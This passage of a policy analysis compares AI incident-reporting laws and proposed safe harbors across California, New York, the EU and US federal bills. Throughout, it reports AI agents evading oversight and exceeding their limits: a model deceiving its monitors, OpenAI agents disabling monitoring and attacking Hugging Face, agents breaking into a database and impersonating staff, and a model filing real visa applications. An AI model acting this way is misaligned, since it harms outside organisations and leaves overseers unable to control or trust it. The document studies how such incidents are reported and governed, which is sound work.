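The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share their reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with a director it accuses.

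The engineer who let the checks lapse is in a weaker position. Admitting the lapse to a manager may well count as a protected disclosure, because it reveals that the company broke its framework. But the company can answer that it is punishing the engineer for missing the checks, not for admitting it. The company might win if its records would soon have exposed the lapse anyway.

European aviation law forbids an airline to punish a mechanic for reporting an honest mistake. SB 53 has no such rule. It was evidently written with an employee who exposes the company in mind, whereas aviation programs depend on people reporting their own mistakes. An engineer who fears for their job may keep quiet about a mistake, and the company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

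### New York's shorter deadline

Ziosi says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, describes the act's reporting and enforcement provisions.

A frontier developer must report to a state office within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company in the example would have to report by Thursday, while California would give it 15 days. As in California, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The report must contain the same information as in California.

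With the shorter deadline, lawyers have less time to polish the report, but engineers also have less time to find out what happened. The company may amend the report as it learns more, but the first version will still exist.

New York exempts the reports from its public records law, even after the office passes them to another government body. But the law also says the office "shall consider" sending incident reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can sue on the same grounds as in California, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The provisions that IRMI describes do not prevent the attorney general from using a report as evidence or as a lead.

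The higher penalty for repeat violations may do little to encourage reporting. If a company faces $3 million for breaking its framework and another $3 million for hiding the incident, it saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is more than about 50%, almost the same as in California. Raising both penalties together makes both hiding the incident and reporting it more expensive.

Private citizens can't sue a company for violating New York's RAISE Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws because the act's duties add to existing ones.

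A company that operates in both California and New York will usually have to file in New York first. New York's office may share the report with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include California officials. If only California restricted how reports are used, its attorney general might still obtain a similar account from New York. Unlike California, New York also requires companies that report under an approved federal rule to send it copies of those reports.

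The provisions that IRMI describes contain no protection for employees. Any protection would have to come from the rest of the act or from New York's general employment law.

### Europe asks for the causes

The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for companies that have trained very powerful models and offer them in Europe. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Article 55 of the act lets others "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which Meta has chosen to do.

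Companies that have signed the code must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The model's deception in the example has not yet harmed anyone, so it might not be reportable in Europe unless it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

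If the company does have to report, Europe requires far more detail than California. The company must analyse the root causes, describe the chain of events, and list the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. To report honestly, the company would have to disclose that nobody checked the model's activity for three weeks, which it could leave out in California.

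A report with a root-cause analysis is much more useful for preventing the next incident, but it also gives the authorities a stronger case against the company. The Commission receives the analysis and can also impose penalties under the rules, which it was due to begin enforcing in August 2026. The EU's aviation regulation bans using reports for this purpose, but Kodama and Chen mention no similar ban for AI reports.

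A company might rely on *Orkem*, which lets companies refuse to admit a violation to the Commission, because a compulsory root cause analysis can come close to such an admission. But the Commission could reply that nobody forced the company to answer, since it chose to sign the code and could have complied in another way.

Companies that sign also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and negative evaluations. Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower law to AI, and Kodama and Chen expected employees with contracts under EU law to have enforceable protection from August 2026. As they describe them, these rules protect people who expose a risk but make no separate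 promise to people who admit an honest mistake.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Required explanation | A short statement and the reasons the event qualifies | The same | Root causes, chain of events and corrective measures |
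| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, which may share reports | A state office, which must consider sending reports to the attorney general | European AI Office |
| Use against the company | No bar; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No bar in the reporting or enforcement provisions; up to $1 million, then $3 million | No promise against it that Kodama and Chen mention |
| Employees | Strong protection for risk staff who disclose dangers or violations | None in the reporting or enforcement provisions | A promise not to retaliate, plus EU whistleblower law |

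### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case is an early sign of how an enforcer may use what an AI company discloses.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its title. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights a community shares. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public by promising that it tested them under strict control.

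According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders to end these practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times that amount, so the total will depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The orders may matter more to the state than the money, because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, while the older laws allow a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

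### Where did the state's information come from?

Much of it came from OpenAI. The company itself announced the breach on July 21 and published a longer report in August. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also relies on two later OpenAI publications. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

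OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua. Bonta treats the rest as a sign that OpenAI lacks transparency.

The difference between the two numbers doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke the law. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. OpenAI could therefore lawfully keep many such incidents to itself. The state has a better argument if it can show that OpenAI's statements gave the public a false impression of how well it controlled its models.

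Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena on September 30. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering it with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge facing every major AI lab.

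OpenAI published more than the law seems to have required, and the state is now quoting some of it in court. A competitor might conclude that it should publish less. But OpenAI could not have kept the July breach secret by staying silent. By its own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which would have been an independent source for the state.

### Below the reporting threshold

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

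Snow's reading is plausible, since a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The part of the definition about deception is less clear. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which resembles the wording of SB 53. But deception is reportable only if it also demonstrates a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so Snow could be right about the threshold even if Bonta's allegation is true.

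If Snow is right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and the state can't seek a penalty for not reporting it. In that case, a limit on how SB 53 reports are used would not have affected this lawsuit, because the state could draw on OpenAI's publications, its answers to investigators and information from Hugging Face. The exemption from public records requests would have made little difference either, because OpenAI had already published its account.

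A restriction that covered only compulsory reports would therefore leave out the events most like aviation's near misses. According to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

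Other laws may apply to some of these events. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that every state requires companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. These duties depend on harm to investors or individuals, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test could still have no clear duty to disclose it.

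When disclosure is voluntary, the company also decides how much outsiders can see. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate the July breach. But it limited them to events over 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. Their report could help other developers understand what the agents did, but it could not settle one of the main questions in the state's case, whether OpenAI had responded properly to earlier warnings.

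The reporting threshold may change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the Legislature made breaches like this one reportable without limiting how reports are used, companies would have to report them to the state, and its Attorney General could immediately use those reports in a lawsuit.

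SB 53 could also support a case against OpenAI that doesn't depend on incident reports. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An enforcer would not need a confidential report to prove such a violation, because anyone can compare what a company has published with what it promised.

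Private groups have also used publicly reported incidents against AI companies. Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press coverage of the July breach and other incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law and asking for court orders instead of money. A rule that prevented the Attorney General from using incident reports would not bind the nonprofits.

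## What use limits have been proposed for AI incident reports?

Members of Congress introduced two bills in the summer of 2026 that would require AI developers to report incidents to the federal government. One would stop governments, prosecutors and private plaintiffs from using a report against the company that filed it. The other would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue. The White House has also told companies to report incidents, and in November its AI task force advised federal agencies to be more lenient with some of the companies that do.

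Neither bill is law, and each will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that at the end of November, companies were still largely deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### What Moran's bill would make companies report

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers pose enough risk to be covered. Those developers would have seven days to report an incident, or less if it posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

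In the earlier example, a company's model deceived its monitoring software after an engineer let the daily checks lapse for three weeks. California requires a report only because the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Moran's bill would require a report for the deception alone. It would also require one when a model tries to gain unauthorised access to other systems, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable.

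Developers would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help people build chemical weapons, even if nothing had gone wrong. They would have to report near misses too, if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than their own safeguards prevented it.

The report must include a detailed description of the incident and any known cause or "safeguard failure". The company would therefore have to disclose the three weeks of missed checks. The bill requires much fuller disclosure of a company's own failures than California does, and it provides much more protection in return.

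### Two bans

Section 2(d)(4) of the bill contains two bans. Under the first, nobody could show the report to a court, obtain it through discovery (in which each side in a case gets documents from the other) or "otherwise" use it in legal proceedings against the company that filed it. The clause's heading mentions only civil actions and administrative proceedings, but its text also covers criminal actions, and courts normally follow the text.

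This ban would also apply to private plaintiffs. Someone hurt by an AI model could still sue the developer, but would have to prove the case without the report.

The ban also covers drafts and messages that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report. The company's logs, its staff's messages on the night of the incident and its ordinary engineering review would remain available to plaintiffs. The US cyber incident law makes a similar distinction. A cautious company might put its frankest analysis in the protected documents and as little as possible in the ordinary ones, even though its engineers are more likely to read the ordinary ones.

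Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Moran's first ban would make that harder, because the government would have a fuller account of the incident than the victim or the judge.

The second ban would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information in a report "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. For example, California's attorney general could not use the federal report to seek a penalty for the missed checks.

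But the company would still have to report to California and, once New York's law takes effect, to New York, because Moran's bill does not replace the state reporting laws. Its report under California law is arguably independent of its report to Commerce. The federal ban would protect the company from California much better if the state accepted the federal report instead of requiring its own, as SB 53 may allow.

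In other respects, the bans are broader than the aviation rules they resemble, because they have no exception for gross negligence, deliberate violations or crimes. Under European law, a mechanic who commits wilful misconduct loses protection, and the FAA's ban on using NASA reports excludes accidents and criminal offences. If an AI company switched off its monitoring on purpose and people died in the cyberattack that followed, prosecutors still couldn't use the company's report against it and would have to rely on other evidence.

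### Enforcing the duty and using other evidence

The bill's savings clauses list three things that the bans do not limit. One is officials' use of a report to enforce the reporting duty itself.

Commerce could fine a company up to $2 million for breaking the reporting rules, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company that hid an incident for 30 days past the deadline would risk a fine of up to $60 million. Even with a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be as high as $6 million. Moran's bill combines a use restriction with a fine for silence, and that combination made reporting cheaper than staying silent in the illustrative airline model.

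The same clause should let Commerce use a company's report as evidence to fine it for leaving out a safeguard failure it knew about. But the exception covers only the reporting section's requirements, and the bill's penalties for breaking them are civil. If federal prosecutors charged an AI developer with the separate crime of giving a regulator a false record, as they did Cruise, the first ban might prevent them from showing the report to the jury.

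Under another savings clause, anyone can still be held liable for the incident if this can be established from information "obtained independently of the report". California's case against OpenAI could go ahead under this clause, because the state relies on the company's publications and its answers to investigators.

The word "independently", together with the ban on "otherwise" using the report in a case, seems to rule out derivative use. If an official read about the missed checks and then demanded the monitoring logs to fine the company for them, the logs would not be an independent source. However, the bill does not specify who must prove where the evidence came from. *Kastigar* puts that burden on prosecutors, but it protects only people, so a company can't rely on it.

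The burden of proof would matter because many people could read the reports. Commerce could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. The same limits would apply to those agencies, but they could let officials who had read a report investigate the company.

Commerce would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the clause that extends the use limits to recipients mentions only agencies. If a chair described the incident at a public hearing and a state investigator read about it in the news, the investigator might claim an independent source, even though the news came from the report.

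### Can an agency prevent a risk without regulating?

The remaining savings clause lets agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on using reports to regulate, because most safety regulation is meant to prevent a risk.

Suppose Commerce learns from the report that a model can deceive the company's monitoring software, and wants to order the company to stop using the model until the problem is fixed. That order would both regulate the company and prevent a risk. The savings clause should prevail, since it begins "Nothing in this paragraph may" limit the use of the report to prevent such a risk. But if the clause covered every rule with a safety purpose, the ban on regulating would prohibit very little.

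A court might compromise by letting an agency act on the danger a report reveals but not use the report to punish the company or impose unrelated burdens. European aviation law similarly lets an authority suspend a licence for safety reasons but not as a punishment. The court might instead limit the savings clause to specific and serious dangers, which would preserve more of the ban.

The choice would matter most for general rules. If ten companies reported that the same kind of monitoring had failed, Commerce might want to require every developer to adopt a better kind. On a strict reading of the ban, that rule would use each company's report to regulate that company. Blocking such rules would defeat much of the purpose of collecting reports. The savings clause probably permits them, but a company that opposed one would have an argument against it in court.

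The clause also gives agencies no new powers. They can use the information, but they would need authority from another law to order a company to stop using a model. Moran's bill lets the Secretary "require corrective action", but only to enforce the bill's own requirements, which are about reporting. If Commerce learned that a model was dangerous, the bill would only let it make the company report more fully.

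The clause would not help state officials, because the bill takes its definition of "agency" from a statute on federal administration that covers only federal bodies. A California official who obtained the information could not use it to regulate the company, even to prevent a disaster.

### The engineer gets no protection

Both bans protect the "covered model developer", which includes any "person or entity" that develops or trains a covered model. However, the developer that files the report will nearly always be a company.

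The engineer who let the checks lapse could therefore still be punished. The report has to describe the safeguard failure, so it may identify the engineer or make the name easy to guess, and the bill would not stop the company from dismissing the engineer over the report. The ban on using the report in court covers only cases against the developer, so it would not apply if prosecutors charged the engineer or the company sued the engineer. The bill also does not protect an employee who tells Commerce that the company has hidden an incident.

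Under Moran's bill, a company would have less to fear from reporting an incident, but its engineers would have just as much reason to hide their mistakes from the company. European aviation law does roughly the reverse, since it protects mechanics much more clearly than airlines.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Its definition of a critical safety incident follows California's, except that unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Under this bill, OpenAI might have had to report all of the more than 80 losses of control it disclosed to California's attorney general, though the definitions do not explain what counts as a "loss of control".

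A developer would have 72 hours to report, as in New York, and the report would contain much the same information as in California. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could issue regulations requiring more information, such as an account of the causes. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially.

The Under Secretary would have to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". But any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and the quarterly summaries that large developers would submit about catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Those attorneys general could also sue developers that break the rules.

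Section 4, which creates the reporting duty, doesn't bar attorneys general from using the reports in those lawsuits. It also requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If the company in the example reported its model's deception, an attorney general could use the report to identify checks the company had missed and sue it for violating its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so three weeks of missed checks could lead to penalties of up to $21 million. The company would have to weigh this against the daily fines it would risk by hiding the incident.

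The company would at least not have to defend itself against two governments at once over the same violation. If the federal Attorney General had already sued, a state could not bring its own case over that violation. If the state had sued first, its case would pause while the federal one went ahead.

The FRONTIER Act depends less than Moran's bill on what companies admit. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor might find the missed checks even if the company never mentioned them. A redacted copy of the auditor's report would go to the federal Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. In the terms of the airline model, Obernolte's bill mainly raises the chance of discovery, unlike Moran's, which mainly makes reporting less risky.

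The ban on false statements in section 4 covers the reports that companies publish when they release a model, but not their incident reports. To penalise a misleading incident report, the government would probably have to argue that the report did not satisfy the reporting duty.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
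| Required explanation | A detailed description, including known causes and safeguard failures | The date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything regulations add |
| Who learns of the report | Commerce, ten leaders and chairs in Congress, and other federal agencies if Commerce shares it | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Use against the company | Barred in court and in government enforcement, with three exceptions | No bar in section 4 |
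| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules | $1 million a day per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework |
| Protection for employees | None | None in section 4 |

### October: the White House demands reports

The White House made its own demands while these bills were pending in Congress. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications on the department's website.

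According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the State Department did not process any of them and that an official there said its systems were not compromised. The next day, Anthropic published a report on this and several other unintended actions by its models, without naming the affected systems.

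California's law does not seem to require reporting the visa applications. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on whether "loss of control" includes a model that strays from a practice form to a real one.

The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan notes that the statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement.

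The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. It also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary recommendations for handling incidents.

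At this stage the administration treated legal liability as a way to make companies take safety seriously. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to cause disputes over who should pay when a model causes harm.

The administration had some reason to press for faster reports. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

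### November: leniency, but for whom?

After meeting again on November 12, the task force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), a summary of a Washington think tank's newsletter. The task force urged agencies to offer at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that AI had improved attacks so much that existing cybersecurity standards might be out of date.

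Some news outlets interpreted this as leniency toward AI developers. The French technology site LeMagIT reported in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) that the task force did not want regulators to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Under that interpretation, the White House had reversed its position within a month.

The other accounts suggest a narrower change. According to the administration's statement, as Reuters reported it, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The task force separately discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The reported statement mentions leniency only for the victims of attacks.

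The advice would therefore fit Hugging Face much better than OpenAI in the July breach. The distinction may not always be so clear, because the task force's wording covers companies that report "vulnerabilities and incidents". A developer whose model broke into another company's system could say it was reporting a vulnerability the model had found.

In early December the administration was preparing a presidential memorandum on the subject, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). The memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so they could limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents to repair or prevent harm. It would cover incidents that no law requires them to disclose. In this account, agencies have 12 months to prepare their measures, whereas in the earlier account 12 months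 is the minimum period of leniency. An official added that companies would remain responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing a repeat.

### What binds the agencies?

Agencies can choose whether to follow the November recommendation, which came from a task force that Reuters describes as a group of advisers. An agency could follow it by not bringing certain cases. A presidential memorandum would carry more weight, but one that told agencies to review their policies would let each decide how much protection to offer within existing law. Such memoranda also usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

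Neither document could bind a state, a court or a private plaintiff. California sued OpenAI four days after the task force's November meeting.

A promise of 12 months' leniency would also be short compared with the five years that agencies generally have after a violation to seek a civil fine. The published accounts of the advice do not make clear whether an agency could wait until the thirteenth month to use a report that a company filed in the eleventh. US airlines faced a similar question when the FAA wanted their routine flight data, and they refused to rely on anything less than a binding regulation.

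The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about cyber threats with one another and the government. Part of that protection covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. But the law was due to expire in December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. If Congress lets it lapse, the administration can ask its agencies for restraint, but it can't restore the statutory protection by itself.

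AI developers have even less protection. The October demand called for immediate reports but did not limit what officials could do with them. Michael's reporting process could add such a limit for federal agencies, but keeping the reports out of state enforcement and private lawsuits would probably take an act of Congress, such as Moran's bill.

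## Should AI incident reports be protected, and against which uses?

AI engineers who report their own mistakes deserve protection for much the same reasons as in aviation. The case for protecting AI companies is weaker. It makes sense to waive fines over near misses that a company reports and promptly fixes, but much less sense to withhold every report from the people an AI system has harmed.

### Why protect developers at all?

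In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends that governments try out safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Most of the brief's other six recommendations would accompany this protection with added duties for developers, who would have to report near misses, preserve certain data, plan how to fix failures and, after a sufficiently serious event, undergo an independent investigation.

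According to the brief, the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that rogue agents breached. A near miss often has no victim who could come forward. If an agent escapes its test environment but stops before reaching anyone else's system, the developer's logs may be the only record.

The developer may not have read those logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A company that expects to be fined for whatever it finds has a reason not to search thoroughly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, companies may skip the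 assessment or do it less rigorously. It suggests letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments get the information without punishing anyone for "proactively uncovering issues".

Candid reports also create legal risk for the companies that file them. A report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Early reports carry an extra risk because the company writes them before it knows all the facts, and an innocent error may later look like a lie.

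OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to do so. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The office might have investigated anyway, since the breach was public. Arnold and Llerena expect that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

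Researchers have proposed quite different kinds of protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosures about their practices. Such immunity could excuse the harm itself, so it needs a much stronger justification than protection that only makes it safer to file a report.

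### Is reporting compulsory anyway?

Critics can object that a government needn't offer protection in exchange for a report it can require. California already requires some reports, and New York and Illinois will too from the start of 2027.

However, these states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta write that no AI "breakout" so far has clearly met it. Arnold and Llerena also raise a logical problem. Before a company can tell whether it must report, it has to know whether its model used deception and whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe, but officials may need the report to answer those same questions.

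Lawmakers could extend the reporting duty to near misses, as GovAI recommends. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, thinks voluntary channels are generally better for these lesser events. Protecting reports could help under either approach, because companies choose what to send through a voluntary channel, and a duty to report near misses is hard to enforce when outsiders rarely hear about them.

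The objection is stronger for incidents that hurt someone. A victim or a journalist may reveal the incident anyway, so the company has less to gain from silence and the government has less reason to reward it for reporting.

### Would companies share without protection?

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The coalition has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a way for organisations to learn from AI security incidents in confidence. Participants would file a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also report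 certain near misses.

SAFE has no formal safe harbor. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. His account is encouraging, but supporting a draft is much easier than submitting an embarrassing report.

Some organisations have also been candid without protection. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into a database and impersonated Epoch staff. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required them to. Trajectory even described a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

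Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Neely also thinks each behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. A company isn't under that pressure when it knows about a near miss and no one else does.

Larger companies have been slower to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

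A safe harbor might not have made either company disclose sooner. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. That suggests the delay came from caution or poor planning as much as from fear of a fine. A deadline for a short first notice would address such delays more directly than a safe harbor.

### Do large companies deserve it?

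In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that AI companies, like pilots, need somewhere to share their failures. Accascina recalls reporting to NASA after clipping the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that limited immunity for AI providers would be "a hard sell" to lawmakers and voters after so many containment failures.

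Flores has a point. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't argue, as a pilot can, that it might lose its livelihood over an honest mistake. It also decides how much to spend on safety and how quickly to launch.

The EU's aviation regulation mostly protects individuals, while Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems, which are usually companies, to report serious incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting by AI agents' operators and developers, overlooks this difference. It cites the aviation regulation as proof that a reporting duty is compatible with non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and it suggests a similar approach for Article 73. But the regulation offers much more support for protecting an engineer who tells the company about a mistake than for sparing the company from punishment by the authorities.

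The FAA's disclosure program for airlines is a closer precedent for protecting companies. It requires airlines to stop the violation and fix its cause. Someone has to check that they do, because in 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed required inspections but kept flying the uninspected planes.

### Would protection weaken deterrence?

If companies expect leniency, they may take less care. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for other AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules, according to Eastland. Draft legislation from a House Democrat would go further by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according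 to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

These positions are compatible with limited protection for reports. A law could waive the regulator's fine for a near miss and still leave the company fully liable if its model later hurts someone. But if lawsuits become easier to win, companies will worry more that plaintiffs could use their reports as evidence, and protection from the regulator's fines alone will reassure them less.

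Protecting incident reports could shield a company that knew about a defect and delayed fixing it. Suppose a developer reports in May that its test environment has a security gap, then puts off the repair. In August an agent escapes through the same gap and destroys a hospital's files. If the law keeps the May report out of court, the hospital must prove that the developer knew about the gap from emails and engineering records, which may not contain the same admission.

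Lawmakers could largely solve this with a deadline for repairs. If the company missed the deadline, the May report would lose its protection, and the hospital could use it. A developer would have good reason to fix what it reported, but it might hesitate to report a problem it didn't yet know how to fix. The rule would therefore have to let developers meet the deadline with temporary measures, such as cutting the agents' internet access while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

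### Where the aviation comparison fails

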